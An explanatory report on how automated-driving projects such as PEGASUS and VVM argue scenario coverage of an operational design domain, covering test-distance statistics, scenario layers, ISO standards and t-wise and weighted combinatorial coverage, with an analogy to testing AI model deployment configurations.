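# Scenario coverage of operational design domains in automated driving, and its use for AI model deployments

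## Why test distance could not prove safety

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without continuous human supervision. Its manufacturer designs it for a stated set of operating conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), such as motorways in ordinary weather at speeds up to 130 km/h. Even a narrow ODD contains far more traffic situations than anyone can test, so a manufacturer seeking approval has to argue that the situations it tested are enough. Measures of scenario coverage support that argument. PEGASUS, a German research project that began in 2016, developed one way to make the argument. There are others in ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any technical fault, and UL 4600, a standard on the safety argument for an autonomous product as a whole. Developers of AI models face a similar task when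 businesses run one model with many different instructions, tools and data sources.

The older way to test a car's safety is to drive it and count what goes wrong until it has covered enough distance. For an automated driving system (ADS), the required distance was calculated to be too long to drive before release, which is why the industry turned to testing with scenarios.

### Domains, scenarios and coverage

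SAE International, the engineering association whose definitions most of the industry uses, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Up to level 2, the driver must watch the system at all times and step in immediately when needed. *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) explains that responsibility passes to the vehicle from level 3. The term automated driving system (ADS) covers levels 3 to 5. The operational design domain (ODD) specifies where and when an ADS has to work. It can refer to road types, weather or time of day, according to *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing of Automated Driving* (Schütt, Steimle and colleagues).

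A scenario is a short stretch of traffic with its road, its participants and what they do, typically about ten seconds long. PEGASUS and much of the later work describe scenarios at three levels of detail. Take a cut-in on a motorway:

- The functional scenario is the situation in words: a car in the left lane moves into the middle lane a short way ahead of the automated car.
- The logical scenario turns the words into parameter ranges. For illustration, the automated car drives at 80 to 130 km/h, the gap when the other car crosses the lane marking is 5 to 80 m, and the other car is anywhere from 40 km/h slower to 20 km/h faster.
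- The concrete scenario has one value for every parameter: 110 km/h, a gap of 25 m, the other car 15 km/h slower. An engineer can run this one in a simulator or on a test track.

"Cut-in" names a scenario category, a class of similar scenarios. *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2022) treats a category as a qualitative abstraction that covers many quantitative scenarios.

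One logical scenario yields a great many concrete ones. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Steininger, 2019), a presentation of the PEGASUS results by an engineer at the testing company TÜV SÜD, gives the example of a car approaching a slow traffic jam on a curve. This scenario has ten parameters, from lane width to raindrop size. Ten values for each would make ten billion concrete scenarios.

Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions or scenarios that the tests or data contain. If an engineer divides the cut-in ranges above into 1,000 combinations and tests 900 of them, coverage is 90%. Completeness is whether the defined set contains everything relevant that occurs in the world. Suppose the engineer tests all 1,000 combinations, but the vehicle cutting in is always a car. On the road, it may also be a lorry with an overhanging load or a motorcycle that was riding between the lanes.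 Coverage is 100%, but the set is incomplete. Engineers can calculate coverage exactly, but they cannot measure completeness with the same precision because nobody has a list of what is missing.

### The zero-failure bound

Testing a car over long distances on public roads doesn't require a list of scenarios. The car encounters situations about as often as it would in service, including ones that no engineer thought of. That leaves the statistical question of how much driving is enough.

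Suppose that the chance of a failure in one unit of exposure, here one kilometre, is p, and that the kilometres are independent of each other. The chance of driving n kilometres with no failure is then

(1 − p)^n.

A high value of p makes a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

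After n kilometres without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per kilometre. To claim with the same confidence that the rate is below some value r, the tester therefore needs about 3/r failure-free kilometres.

The bound holds only if p stays constant during the test, events in one kilometre do not affect the next, and the test kilometres resemble those the car will drive in service. A fleet that tests mostly on dry weekday mornings does not meet the last condition, however far it drives. The statistical model seems reasonable for traffic accidents. In his dissertation at the Technical University of Darmstadt, *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving*, Wachenfeld (2017) treats accidents as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that occur independently at a steady average rate. He looked for grounds to reject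 the model and found none.

### Why PEGASUS arrived at a factor of ten

According to Steininger's figures, human drivers on German motorways cover 614 million km between fatal accidents. Showing with 95% confidence that the automated driving system met its target of half that risk would require 6.14 billion km of test driving. A hundred cars driving at 100 km/h day and night would take seventy years to cover that distance.

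The zero-failure bound gives a smaller number. Human drivers average one fatal accident per 614 million km, so half the human risk is one per 1,228 million km. The bound requires three times that distance, about 3.7 billion km, which is six times the human interval. The presentation shows no derivation for its factor of ten, but the factor fits a calculation that includes the chance of passing the test.

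An ADS with exactly half the human risk would have three fatal accidents on average in those 3.7 billion km. Its chance of having none is 5%, so the test would reject it 19 times out of 20 even though it meets the target. To have an even chance of passing, the ADS would need to be between eight and nine times as safe as human drivers.

A more useful test allows some accidents and compares their number with what human drivers would have had. Over ten intervals, human drivers have ten fatal accidents on average, and an ADS with half the risk has five. Under the Poisson model, a system at the human rate would have four or fewer only about 3% of the time, so a result of four or fewer supports the claim that the ADS is safer than human drivers at better than 95% confidence. Five accidents would not meet that level, because a system at the human rate has five or fewer about 7% of the time. The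 ADS with half the risk would have four or fewer in about 44% of such tests. A system twice as safe as human drivers therefore needs roughly ten intervals to have an even chance of showing that it is safer at all.

The 95% confidence therefore applies to the claim that the system is "safer than human drivers", while the halved risk is an assumption about the system under test. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is at most half that of human drivers, with accidents allowed, would require a longer test. Other estimates for Germany are similar. Schütt and colleagues attribute a figure of more than six billion kilometres to Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner, and Riedmaier and colleagues cite 6.6 billion for a motorway system.

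### The American figures

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made the same kind of calculation for all American roads. They started from 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for 2013. Their zero-failure formula is the one above in other symbols: with reliability R = 1 − p and confidence C, the required distance is n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R). They then asked for more than a clean record, with these results, all at 95% confidence:

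| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

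A fleet of 100 cars running around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about five centuries to drive the 11 billion. If the improvement over human drivers were 5% instead of 20%, the 11 billion miles would rise to 215 billion.

The columns for injuries and crashes are more hopeful, and Kalra and Paddock accept that a test fleet could demonstrate something about crashes within years. But a low crash rate is evidence about fatal accidents only if the two rates move together for an ADS. They may not, because an ADS could have few minor collisions and still fail badly in a rare situation at high speed. The human figures are also uncertain, because people fail to report many injuries and crashes. The human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a test that lasts decades would end with a comparison against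 drivers and cars of another era. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, so their distances are optimistic.

In both countries, the safer human drivers are in a given ODD, the further an ADS has to drive to show that it is as safe as they are. Motorways are therefore one of the hardest places to prove safety by distance, because their accident rate is low, even though the absence of pedestrians and oncoming traffic makes them the easiest place to build an ADS for.

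### The approval trap

Carmakers had released cars for decades without billions of test kilometres because they could rely on the driver. A conventional test shows that trained drivers can control the car in a number of example situations. This is accepted as enough because licensed drivers have experience of traffic and can deal with situations that were not tested. An ADS has no such driver, so this reason for testing only a few examples no longer applies, and the manufacturer has to show that the system itself can drive.

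Wachenfeld describes an "approval trap", a problem he had worked on with Winner. The accident record is the only accepted measure of whether a driver is safer than other drivers. An ADS's record becomes long enough for this comparison only when many people use the system, but many people can use it only after approval. He concludes that a statistical proof of safety from real driving is not economically feasible before mass use.

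A test distance is evidence about the software version that drove it. If the manufacturer alters the software, p may have changed, and Schütt and colleagues note that all the testing then has to start again. A developer who finds a fault after four billion kilometres would have to choose between keeping the evidence and repairing the fault. Most of the evidence may still apply after a small repair, but to claim this the developer has to know which situations the repair affects, and a total of kilometres contains no information about situations.

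Some engineers conclude that nobody should demand statistical proof of safety before release. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, point to aviation, where each new generation of airliners began with a higher rate of fatal accidents than the existing fleet and had the lowest rate after five to ten years. Manufacturers had not proved statistically that the new aircraft were safer, but strict incident reporting let them find and correct faults. The precedent supports releasing automated vehicles under close monitoring, provided that road traffic gets incident reporting of similar quality. It leaves open how much evidence of safety a manufacturer must provide before release.

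### What scenarios were to replace

Most motorway kilometres are uneventful, and an ADS that follows an empty lane for an hour gives the tester almost no new information. Scenario-based testing, as Riedmaier and colleagues describe it, leaves out these stretches, along with harmless events such as a cut-in far ahead by a car that is pulling away. What remains is a finite set of demanding situations. Engineers can run most of them in simulation and repeat the whole set after every software change, which avoids the worst problem with the distance test, having to drive the full distance again after each change.

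Scenario-based testing creates a new burden of proof, because engineers can test only a finite subset of the scenarios that the ODD allows. Riedmaier and colleagues state that a perfect result on that subset does not guarantee safety across the whole ODD, and they call the choice of scenarios the unresolved issue of the approach. Formal verification would close the gap by mathematically proving safety for every scenario in the ODD, but it does not yet scale to systems as complex as an ADS.

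Someone therefore has to show that Û is sufficient, which involves both properties defined earlier. The tests must cover the set of scenarios that the engineers wrote down, and that set must be complete enough for the real world. Random driving addressed completeness slowly, because situations arose by chance on the road. When engineers choose the situations, the tests omit any they failed to imagine, and the results don't reveal the omission. Junietz and colleagues call such situations "unknown unknowns" and hold that nobody can test them. The results of individual tests must also be combined. Passing one cut-in test shows only that the vehicle handled that cut-in. To get from thousands of such results to an expected number of accidents per kilometre, the engineers need the exposure of each scenario, meaning how often it occurs in real use.

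### The same question for AI models

AI models are also used under conditions that their developers did not test individually. An operator, the business or developer that builds a product on a model, writes standing instructions for it (the operator prompt) and gives it tools, such as a web browser or access to a customer database. The operator may also connect a store of documents for retrieval, switch on memory of earlier conversations, train the model further on its own data (fine-tuning), and add safeguards. A combination of these six components is a deployment configuration. If each component had only ten variants, there would be a million configurations, and the real variants, many of them free text, have no natural limit. The developer tests the model in some configurations before release, and operators build others afterwards. A model that handles a customer's request safely without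 tools may handle it differently when it can issue refunds and the operator prompt includes an instruction to close cases quickly. Like the engineer with a finite Û, the developer has results for the configurations it chose and needs a reason to believe that those results are sufficient for the ones operators will build.

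## How PEGASUS turned a driving domain into test cases

PEGASUS had to find a method that the whole industry could accept for choosing scenarios and arguing from the results. Its 17 partners, who worked from January 2016 to June 2019, included the carmakers Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen, the suppliers Bosch and Continental, TÜV SÜD and the Technical University of Darmstadt. The project reported a cost of about 34.5 million euros, including 16.3 million in public subsidies. *PEGASUS* (Speh, Brade and colleagues), Bosch's final report on its part of the work, names the German Aerospace Center (DLR) as coordinator.

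PEGASUS (2019) stated that its objective was to develop a test procedure that would help bring automated driving into practice quickly; the project did not have to approve a vehicle. The partners had to work out how good an automated vehicle must be and how a manufacturer can show that a vehicle meets that standard. From the start, their open questions included how to ensure that the relevant test runs were complete.

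The PEGASUS project developed its method on one example, a Level 3 motorway chauffeur. This function drives at 0 to 130 km/h on motorways and similar roads with lane markings. It follows other vehicles in stop-and-go traffic, changes lanes, brakes in an emergency and avoids collisions.

One cut-in scenario in Bosch's report can be followed through the whole method. A motorcycle overtakes the automated car and cuts in just ahead of it, while another vehicle follows close behind. The car may hit the motorcycle if it brakes too little, or be hit from behind if it brakes too hard. Speh and colleagues want the car to brake early and gently, and perhaps move towards the right edge of its lane to give the rider room.

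### From requirements to the scenario database

The method starts with requirements, which engineers derive from traffic law, technical standards and the description of the function. In an early version of that description, the system recognised a wet road when the driver switched on the wipers or a rain sensor responded. The later version uses information sent to the car by roadside infrastructure, because a driver who is not watching the road will not switch on the wipers, and Bosch did not consider the rain sensor reliable enough. Braking takes longer on a wet road, so the system must have this information before the motorcycle cuts in.

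Next, the engineers collect recordings. PEGASUS used test drives, simulations, driving-simulator studies, accident records, and field studies that observe ordinary drivers over long periods. According to Speh and colleagues, the origin of a scenario determines what a test result can prove:

- If the cut-in comes from an accident that a human driver caused, a pass supports the claim that the ADS is better than human drivers. A failure shows only that it is no better in this situation.
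- If it comes from a near miss that a human driver handled, a failure counts against the ADS in the comparison with human drivers.
- If engineers constructed it because they suspect a weakness of the ADS, such as a radar that overlooks narrow vehicles, a failure counts against the ADS in any comparison. A pass removes a suspicion but doesn't show that the ADS is better than a human driver.

The recordings then go into the scenario database, which the Aachen engineering company fka ran for the project. Software converts them into a common format, calculates measures such as how critical each situation was, and assigns each situation to a logical scenario. A recorded cut-in supplies one value for each parameter (the speeds, the gap and the lane width), so many cut-ins together supply a distribution for each. Suppose the database holds 2,000 cut-ins by motorcycles, and the gap was under 10 m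 in 40 of them. Such gaps then have an exposure of 2% among those cut-ins. The exposure in traffic could differ if 2,000 recordings are too few to represent it.

Criticality measures help engineers find demanding situations among uneventful ones, but Speh and colleagues warn against using them to look for weaknesses in the ADS. When a motorcycle cuts in with a comfortable gap, the situation is harmless for a human driver, so a criticality filter discards it. It becomes dangerous only if the ADS loses track of the motorcycle, and a recording of human driving would not show that.

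### Six layers for describing a scenario

To compare scenarios, engineers have to describe them in the same way. PEGASUS used a six-layer model, and *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) later refined it for cities. The PEGASUS model grew out of an earlier one with four layers. Researchers added a fifth by separating the road from its signs and markings, and then added digital information as a sixth.

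| Layer | PEGASUS, for motorways | Refinement for cities | In the motorcycle cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road: course, lanes, surface | Road network, with permanent signs, markings and traffic lights | Lane width, curve radius |
| 2 | Traffic infrastructure: signs, markings, barriers | Roadside structures, such as buildings | Speed limit, lane markings |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Lanes narrowed by roadworks, if any |
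| 4 | Moving and movable objects and their manoeuvres | Dynamic objects | The three vehicles, their speeds and gaps |
| 5 | Environment: weather, light | Environmental conditions | Rain, low sun |
| 6 | Digital information: map data, radio messages | Digital information, including the states of traffic lights | The message that the road is wet |

The layers needed refining partly because cities have roadside buildings, which the motorway version did not include. Scholtes and colleagues also found that earlier publications had moved objects between layers and renamed the layers, so two engineers could describe the same road differently. The team therefore wrote rules for difficult cases. A traffic light belongs in layer 1 because it stays in place throughout a scenario, but its changing state belongs in layer 6. A warning beacon used only for roadworks belongs in layer 3. Potholes and manhole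 covers belong in layer 1 as part of the road.

The layers describe what is physically there, not what anyone intends or should do. Engineers can therefore use the same description for different systems and select the layers they need. A test of route planning may need only the road, traffic guidance and moving objects, while a sensor test also needs the weather and the roadside.

The model serves as a checklist for completeness. An engineer who goes through the layers is less likely to forget rain or roadworks, but the model cannot supply an object that nobody thinks of, such as the lorry with an overhanging load.

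### Standard attributes and tags

Two international standards later set common terms for part of this work. ISO 34503 (2023) specifies how to describe an ODD, using a hierarchy of attributes under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers the road and its fixtures, which the PEGASUS model spreads over layers 1 to 3. Dynamic elements correspond roughly to layer 4. Connectivity, a separate layer in PEGASUS, falls under environmental conditions with weather and light. With these attributes, a manufacturer can state that the ODD includes motorways with lane markings and excludes heavy snow, and an authority can check the statement item by item.

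The standard also defines the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions that the vehicle will actually meet. An ODD description that omits something relevant in this domain is incomplete, even if the tests cover every attribute it lists.

ISO 34504 (2024) categorizes scenarios using tags, which are short labels that describe a scenario. The example might have the tags "motorcycle", "lane change in front of the automated vehicle" and "rain". Engineers can then search databases from different companies for the same kind of scenario and count the matches. This count is a coarse measure of coverage, because a database could hold 500 scenarios with all three tags but none in the dangerous part of the range if every gap is over 30 m.

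Neither standard covers the step from scenarios to test cases, which is the subject of ISO 34505. BSI published that standard in Britain as *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025). According to BSI, its scope includes methods and criteria for evaluating how far test cases cover the requirements and the operational domain.

### Choosing and running the tests

The PEGASUS database supplies logical scenarios with the ranges and exposure of their parameters. Engineers add pass criteria and then divide the testing among simulation, test track and public road.

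The engineers test the chauffeur's software, rather than the complete car, by simulating all the logical scenarios. They can't run every combination of parameters, so software varies the parameters automatically and looks for critical cases, such as collisions. For the motorcycle, the search might show that collisions cluster where the gap is under 12 m, the road is wet and the following vehicle is close.

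Engineers run a selection of the cases on a test track. Some are cases that proved critical in simulation, and others are chosen by hand, for example from the international regulation on steering systems or from consumer ratings. The engineers drive the real car through one of the wet cut-ins, simulate the same run, and compare the two. If the real car needs five metres more to slow down than the simulated one, the simulation results for short gaps are in doubt.

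Road tests follow instructions on route, weather, time of day and special features, but PEGASUS did not link them directly to the logical test cases. Testers cannot arrange for a motorcyclist in real traffic to cut in at 12 m. The drives are partly meant to find "surprises", which go into the database and which engineers can replay in simulation. Because nobody selects what happens on these drives, they bear more directly on completeness than any other part of the method.

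A team at the Technical University of Braunschweig, working for Bosch, developed a procedure for assigning each test to the cheapest adequate test bench and tried it on a simple cut-in. The procedure requires a measure of how valid each simulation and sensor model is. Speh and colleagues report that no such measures were available and that PEGASUS did not settle the question. This gap affects most of the evidence, because the approach shifts most of the testing into simulation.

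Scoring the results was difficult because some collisions could not have been avoided by any driver. For example, if the rider cuts in at 5 m without signalling, the car may hit the rider even if it brakes as hard as it can. Bosch proposed judging the ADS by whether it helped to cause the danger. The ADS would be at fault if it reacted wrongly or too late, created the danger by its own manoeuvre, or failed to anticipate a danger that it could have prevented with little disadvantage to itself. Failure to anticipate is difficult to judge because each driver's best choice depends on what the other is about to do. The partners ran out of time to develop the measure and left it to later projects.

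### Where the safety argument claims coverage

At the end of the method, the results go into a safety argument. Roland Galbas, an editor of the later VVM position paper, sets out its structure in five layers, which have nothing to do with the six layers of the scenario model:

- Layer 0 is the acceptance model, the account of what would make the system acceptable.
- Layer 1 contains the top-level safety goals.
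- Layer 2 is the logical structure of the argument.
- Layer 3 contains the actions, methods and tools.
- Layer 4 is the evidence.

The result of a motorcycle test is evidence in layer 4. Whether engineers can infer anything about other cut-ins from this one test depends on how they selected it. Selection is one of the methods in layer 3, which is the layer where coverage is claimed.

Engineers select test cases by sorting the scenarios into equivalence classes, based on the functions the ADS needs in them, their criticality and their content, such as whether a motorcycle is involved. They test one representative from each class and let it stand for the rest. If there are 200 classes and the ADS passes all 200 tests, the claim is that it can handle every scenario in those classes, even though most of the parameter values inside them remain untested.

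The inference is valid only if all members of a class would have the same result, which is not guaranteed. Suppose a rider cuts in with the same gap and speeds on the same road in two scenarios, but in one of them wears dark clothing against a low sun. Both scenarios require the same braking and are equally critical, so they may well fall into the same class, but the camera may recognise the rider in only one.

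PEGASUS had a partial check for such errors, in which engineers varied the scenarios that the ADS had passed. If a variation led to a failure, the class was wrong. Speh and colleagues suggest using as variations the scenarios that the selection left out, which would test the assumption where it is weakest without extra work. Even if the ADS passes every variation tested, the class could still be wrong.

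In assessing the method, Speh and colleagues distinguish between unused evidence, which a test could have produced but didn't, and an unfounded argument, which goes beyond the evidence. Their summary table lists selection as free of unfounded arguments because it only chooses scenarios and doesn't alter them. A few paragraphs later, they write that selection does produce unfounded arguments when the classes are wrong. The later statement is more convincing, because if one test stands for a hundred untested scenarios and the class is wrong, there is no evidence for the hundred results the argument depends on.

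The argument gives reasons to believe that the method is suitable for showing that a motorway ADS is safe. Some partners thought it argued that the tested vehicles themselves were safe, and Speh and colleagues report that they had to correct this misunderstanding in meetings and telephone conferences.

### What PEGASUS left unproved

The partners had hoped to express the safety of an ADS as a single number. According to Speh and colleagues, they gave this up because they could not guarantee that the scenarios were complete or determine how probable a concrete scenario was. They therefore had no basis for a comparison with accident statistics.

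The difficulty is clearer if the probability of an accident is split into three factors:

P(accident) = P(potentially critical situation) × P(critical | potentially critical) × P(accident | critical).

Tests of single scenarios such as a cut-in estimate the last factor. The other two depend on how the ADS drives the rest of the time, and recordings of human drivers may not predict them well. An ADS that keeps the legal distance leaves more room in front than most people do, so other vehicles will probably cut in more often. Suppose it meets three times as many critical cut-ins as a human driver and is half as likely to have an accident in each. It would then have one and a half times as many cut-in accidents as the human driver, despite passing every comparison in the cut-in tests.

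The list of situations was also open-ended. Bosch's engineers treated any conceivable motorway situation as a possible use case while the chauffeur is active. They could not work through all the combinations, so they defined examples and did not claim that the set was complete. They left out misuse and situations in which the system hands control back to the driver. Leaving out handovers is a considerable omission, because a Level 3 function relies on the driver to take over when prompted.

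The method also could do little to find unknown triggering conditions, the conditions in a scenario that turn a weakness of the system into hazardous behaviour. Speh and colleagues write that the method might find one by chance, when someone selects or varies a scenario that contains it. The method is much more useful for describing the conditions that engineers already know.

Speh and colleagues nevertheless found the method coherent. They thought experience could reduce the problem of unused evidence, because missing evidence often makes the result more cautious than it needs to be. That reasoning does not hold where the missing test would have revealed a failure, a case they themselves mark as critical. They did not accept learning by experience for unfounded arguments. They considered the method inadmissible for release until someone extends it to remove those doubts, because it could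 systematically accept systems whose risk is too high.

### How VVM argued coverage of city traffic

Two successor projects extended the approach from motorways to city driving, at automation levels 4 and 5. VVM (Verification and Validation Methods) ran from July 2019 to June 2023 with 23 partners. SET Level, which overlapped with it, supplied the simulation architecture for testing components such as sensor models and driving functions.

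A city has many more kinds of situation than a motorway, so VVM looked for ways to group them. Galbas (2020) describes a criticality analysis in which engineers identify the factors associated with critical situations, model how they cause the danger, and classify scenarios by these causes. A motorcycle emerging from behind a lorry and a child stepping out from behind a parked van may belong to the same class, because in both cases something hides a road user until late. Mosebach (2022) shows how the data then flow from functional to logical to concrete scenarios, drawing on driving recordings, accident data and expert knowledge.

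The project's *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (Galbas, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) claims that its model of the ODD is a valid and "sufficiently complete" image of the ODD. This is a stronger claim about coverage than any in Bosch's report on PEGASUS. The model consists of a set of "CORE scenarios" and a database of their parameters. These are logical scenarios, and the set has to be as small as possible, free of overlap, able to represent the uses and hazards of the ADS, and sufficiently complete as a representation of the ODD. Engineers use the same set for design, hazard analysis and testing, which makes it easier to notice a gap between what they designed for and what they tested.

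VVM supports the claim with three arguments. It has a method for describing the elements of the ODD sufficiently completely, a formal proof that the method can generate a sufficiently complete model, and a validation step in which engineers compare the model with real traffic and find no new unknown scenario.

The first two arguments, which concern the method and the model, cannot show that the model matches the world, because a proof about a model starts from the elements that somebody put into it. CORE scenarios are also defined partly by their sufficient completeness, so calling a set of scenarios CORE assumes part of what has to be shown. Galbas and colleagues do not quantify "sufficiently", and they describe the argumentation concepts as not fully formalised.

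The claim therefore depends mostly on the validation step. Engineers assign each situation in recorded traffic to a CORE scenario, measure coverage, and treat whatever doesn't fit as a gap in the model. This is better than asking experts whether they have forgotten anything. The zero-failure bound applies here too, under the same conditions as before. To show that new kinds of scenario turn up less than once in a million kilometres, a test fleet has to drive about three million without meeting one. That distance is feasible, but the bound doesn't show how dangerous the remaining kinds are.

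The filter can detect only what its parameters express. Galbas and colleagues state that the validation is relative to the CORE scenarios and their declared parameters. If the model records the position, speed and size of a vehicle that cuts in, the motorcycle fits the model. So does a lorry with steel beams projecting two metres behind it, if the recorded size leaves out the beams. The software classifies the lorry as an ordinary cut-in, and the check reports no new scenario.

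## Covering combinations of scenario parameters

Adding a parameter for the length of a lorry's load makes the cut-in model more complete, but engineers then have to decide how many lengths to test, at which gaps and in which weather. Each added parameter multiplies the number of concrete scenarios.

### How one cut-in becomes 8 × 10^23 scenarios

If a logical scenario has N parameters and parameter i has v_i values, the number of concrete scenarios is

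v_1 × v_2 × … × v_N.

Speeds and gaps are continuous, so engineers first have to discretise them by choosing a step size. A gap range of 5 to 80 m has 16 values in steps of 5 m and 76 in steps of 1 m.

*Which Scenarios Need to be Tested to Ensure Automated Driving Safety*, an Opel presentation by Weber, Frerichs and Eberle, puts the number of concrete scenarios for a motorway cut-in at about 8 × 10^23. It credits the figure to Christian Amersbach and Hermann Winner of the Technical University of Darmstadt, but doesn't give the step sizes behind it. In their own analysis of a cut-in, Weber and colleagues identified 22 parameters that might influence the result. Twelve values for each would give 5.5 × 10^23 combinations, so the published total corresponds to an average of slightly more than 12 values per parameter. The number of values would vary between parameters, because lane width needs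 only a few and the position of the sun needs many. A simulator that ran a million of these scenarios every second would need about 25 billion years to run them all.

The total is very sensitive to the step size:

| Change to the 22 parameters | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10^23 |
| Step size of one parameter halved | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| All step sizes halved | 3 × 10^30 |
| All step sizes doubled | 2 × 10^17 |

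Even the coarsest grid in the table would occupy the same simulator for six thousand years.

Engineers also have to choose which parameters to use, and *Comparison of Parametrization Approaches for Scenario-Based Testing* notes that they have no common basis for this choice. Foretellix's *Vehicle Cut In evaluation scenario*, the documentation for a commercial test tool, describes a cut-in model that can limit the distance between the two vehicles by headway in seconds, with a default range of 0 to 5. One second of headway is 22 m at 80 km/h and 36 m at 130 km/h, so a grid with equal steps in seconds contains different scenarios from a grid with equal steps in metres.

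The order in which vehicles act adds further combinations. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) describes a country road on which n cars overtake a tractor while m cars come the other way. Counting only the possible orderings, and not differences in speed, there are at least (n!)² × C(m+n, n) concrete scenarios, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five cars in each direction, that is over 3.6 million scenarios.

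### Covering every pair of values

Engineers can use t-wise coverage to avoid testing every combination of parameter values. They count the combinations of values of any t parameters that appear in at least one test. Full pairwise coverage (t = 2) means that every pair of values from two different parameters appears in at least one test.

Suppose a cut-in has four parameters with three values each: the vehicle cutting in, the weather, the light and the gap. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 concrete scenarios. The four parameters form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 54 value pairs. Nine tests are enough to cover them all:

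| Test | Vehicle | Weather | Light | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car | Dry | Day | 10 m |
| 2 | Car | Rain | Dusk | 60 m |
| 3 | Car | Fog | Night | 25 m |
| 4 | Lorry | Dry | Dusk | 25 m |
| 5 | Lorry | Rain | Night | 10 m |
| 6 | Lorry | Fog | Day | 60 m |
| 7 | Motorcycle | Dry | Night | 60 m |
| 8 | Motorcycle | Rain | Day | 25 m |
| 9 | Motorcycle | Fog | Dusk | 10 m |

A test with k parameters covers C(k, t) combinations of t values, a count that *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) sets out formally. Here each test covers six pairs, and nine tests cover 9 × 6 = 54, so no pair occurs twice. No smaller suite could cover every pair, because combining the three vehicles with the three kinds of weather already takes nine tests.

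The suite includes a motorcycle in rain (test 8), a motorcycle at 10 m (test 9) and rain at 10 m (test 5), but not a motorcycle at 10 m in rain. An ADS that fails only when all three occur together passes every test. The four parameters have 108 combinations of three values, and the nine tests cover 36 of them, so the suite's 3-wise coverage is 33% even though its pairwise coverage is 100%. Covering all 108 takes at least 27 tests.

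A suite with full t-wise coverage needs at least as many tests as the product of the numbers of values of the t parameters with the most values. For 22 parameters with 12 values each, that is 144 tests for pairs, 1,728 for triples and about 62 billion for t = 10. Actual suites are often larger, because the tests cannot always be arranged without repeating combinations. With t = 3, halving the step size of the three parameters with the most values multiplies the minimum by eight, while somewhat smaller steps for a parameter with fewer values, such as lane width, may not change it.

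### How many conditions a failure needs

A small t is enough only if failures depend on few parameters at a time. The evidence that they do comes from ordinary software. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed error reports from several fields and found no failure that needed more than six conditions to coincide.

If the same limit applied to an ADS, a suite with full 6-wise coverage would trigger every failure, provided that the parameter list includes the relevant conditions, the grid includes the relevant values, and each failure occurs every time its conditions are present. The last assumption is doubtful for sensors, which can detect a motorcycle in one run and miss it in the next under the same conditions.

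The limit itself is also open to doubt. Error reports record only failures that somebody noticed, and a failure that requires eight conditions at once would rarely occur while anyone was watching. Programmers of ordinary software usually write explicit branches for particular conditions, such as an empty field or an expired date, but a neural network that recognises vehicles has no such branches for rain or motorcycles, and its output may depend on the whole image. A motorcycle at a short gap in the rain, with a rider in dark clothing against a low sun, already combines five conditions.

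Nobody had comparable failure data for driving systems when Amersbach and Winner needed a value for t in 2019. They argued that t = 1 would be too low because traffic accidents usually have several causes, and assumed t = 3 in the best case and t = 10 in the worst. For a set of nine motorway scenarios, this gave 6.8 million tests in the best case and 6.7 × 10^14 in the worst, about a hundred million times as many. A large simulation centre could run the smaller suite but not the larger one, and without data on driving failures there was no way to tell which was needed.

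### Coverage with weights

t-wise coverage treats all combinations as equally important and is satisfied with one test for each. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, proposed a version in which engineers can demand more data for some combinations than for others. They designed it for the images used to train and test neural networks, but it works for scenarios too.

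Experts list the operating conditions, divide each into classes, and give every class a whole-number weight. For any k conditions, the required number of data points for a combination c of classes is normally the product of their weights, w(c). If the data set contains n(c) such points, its k-projection coverage is

Σ min(n(c), w(c)) / Σ w(c),

where both sums run over every choice of k conditions and every possible combination of their classes. The minimum prevents a surplus of easy data from making up for a shortage elsewhere. A thousand images of cars on a dry road count only up to the required number.

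With all weights equal to 1, the measure is the same as t-wise coverage with t = k. Suppose an engineer gives motorcycles a weight of 2 and rain a weight of 3 in the cut-in example. The suite then needs six tests with a motorcycle in rain but has only one. Over all pairs, the required total rises from 54 to 83, so the coverage of the same nine tests falls from 100% to 65%. Coverage therefore depends on the experts' judgement of importance, and a manufacturer could raise it by lowering the weights. An authority would have to agree on the weights before seeing the tests.

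The reason for using a small k is to limit computation. If each of n conditions has m classes and all weights are 1, covering every full combination takes m^n data points, which grows exponentially with n. For fixed k, there are C(n, k) × m^k combinations to cover, which grows only polynomially. In an example with 20 conditions of three classes, Cheng and colleagues count 3,486,784,401 full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. They give 10,260 for triples, which appears to be an error, since there are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions and 27 combinations for each, making 30,780.

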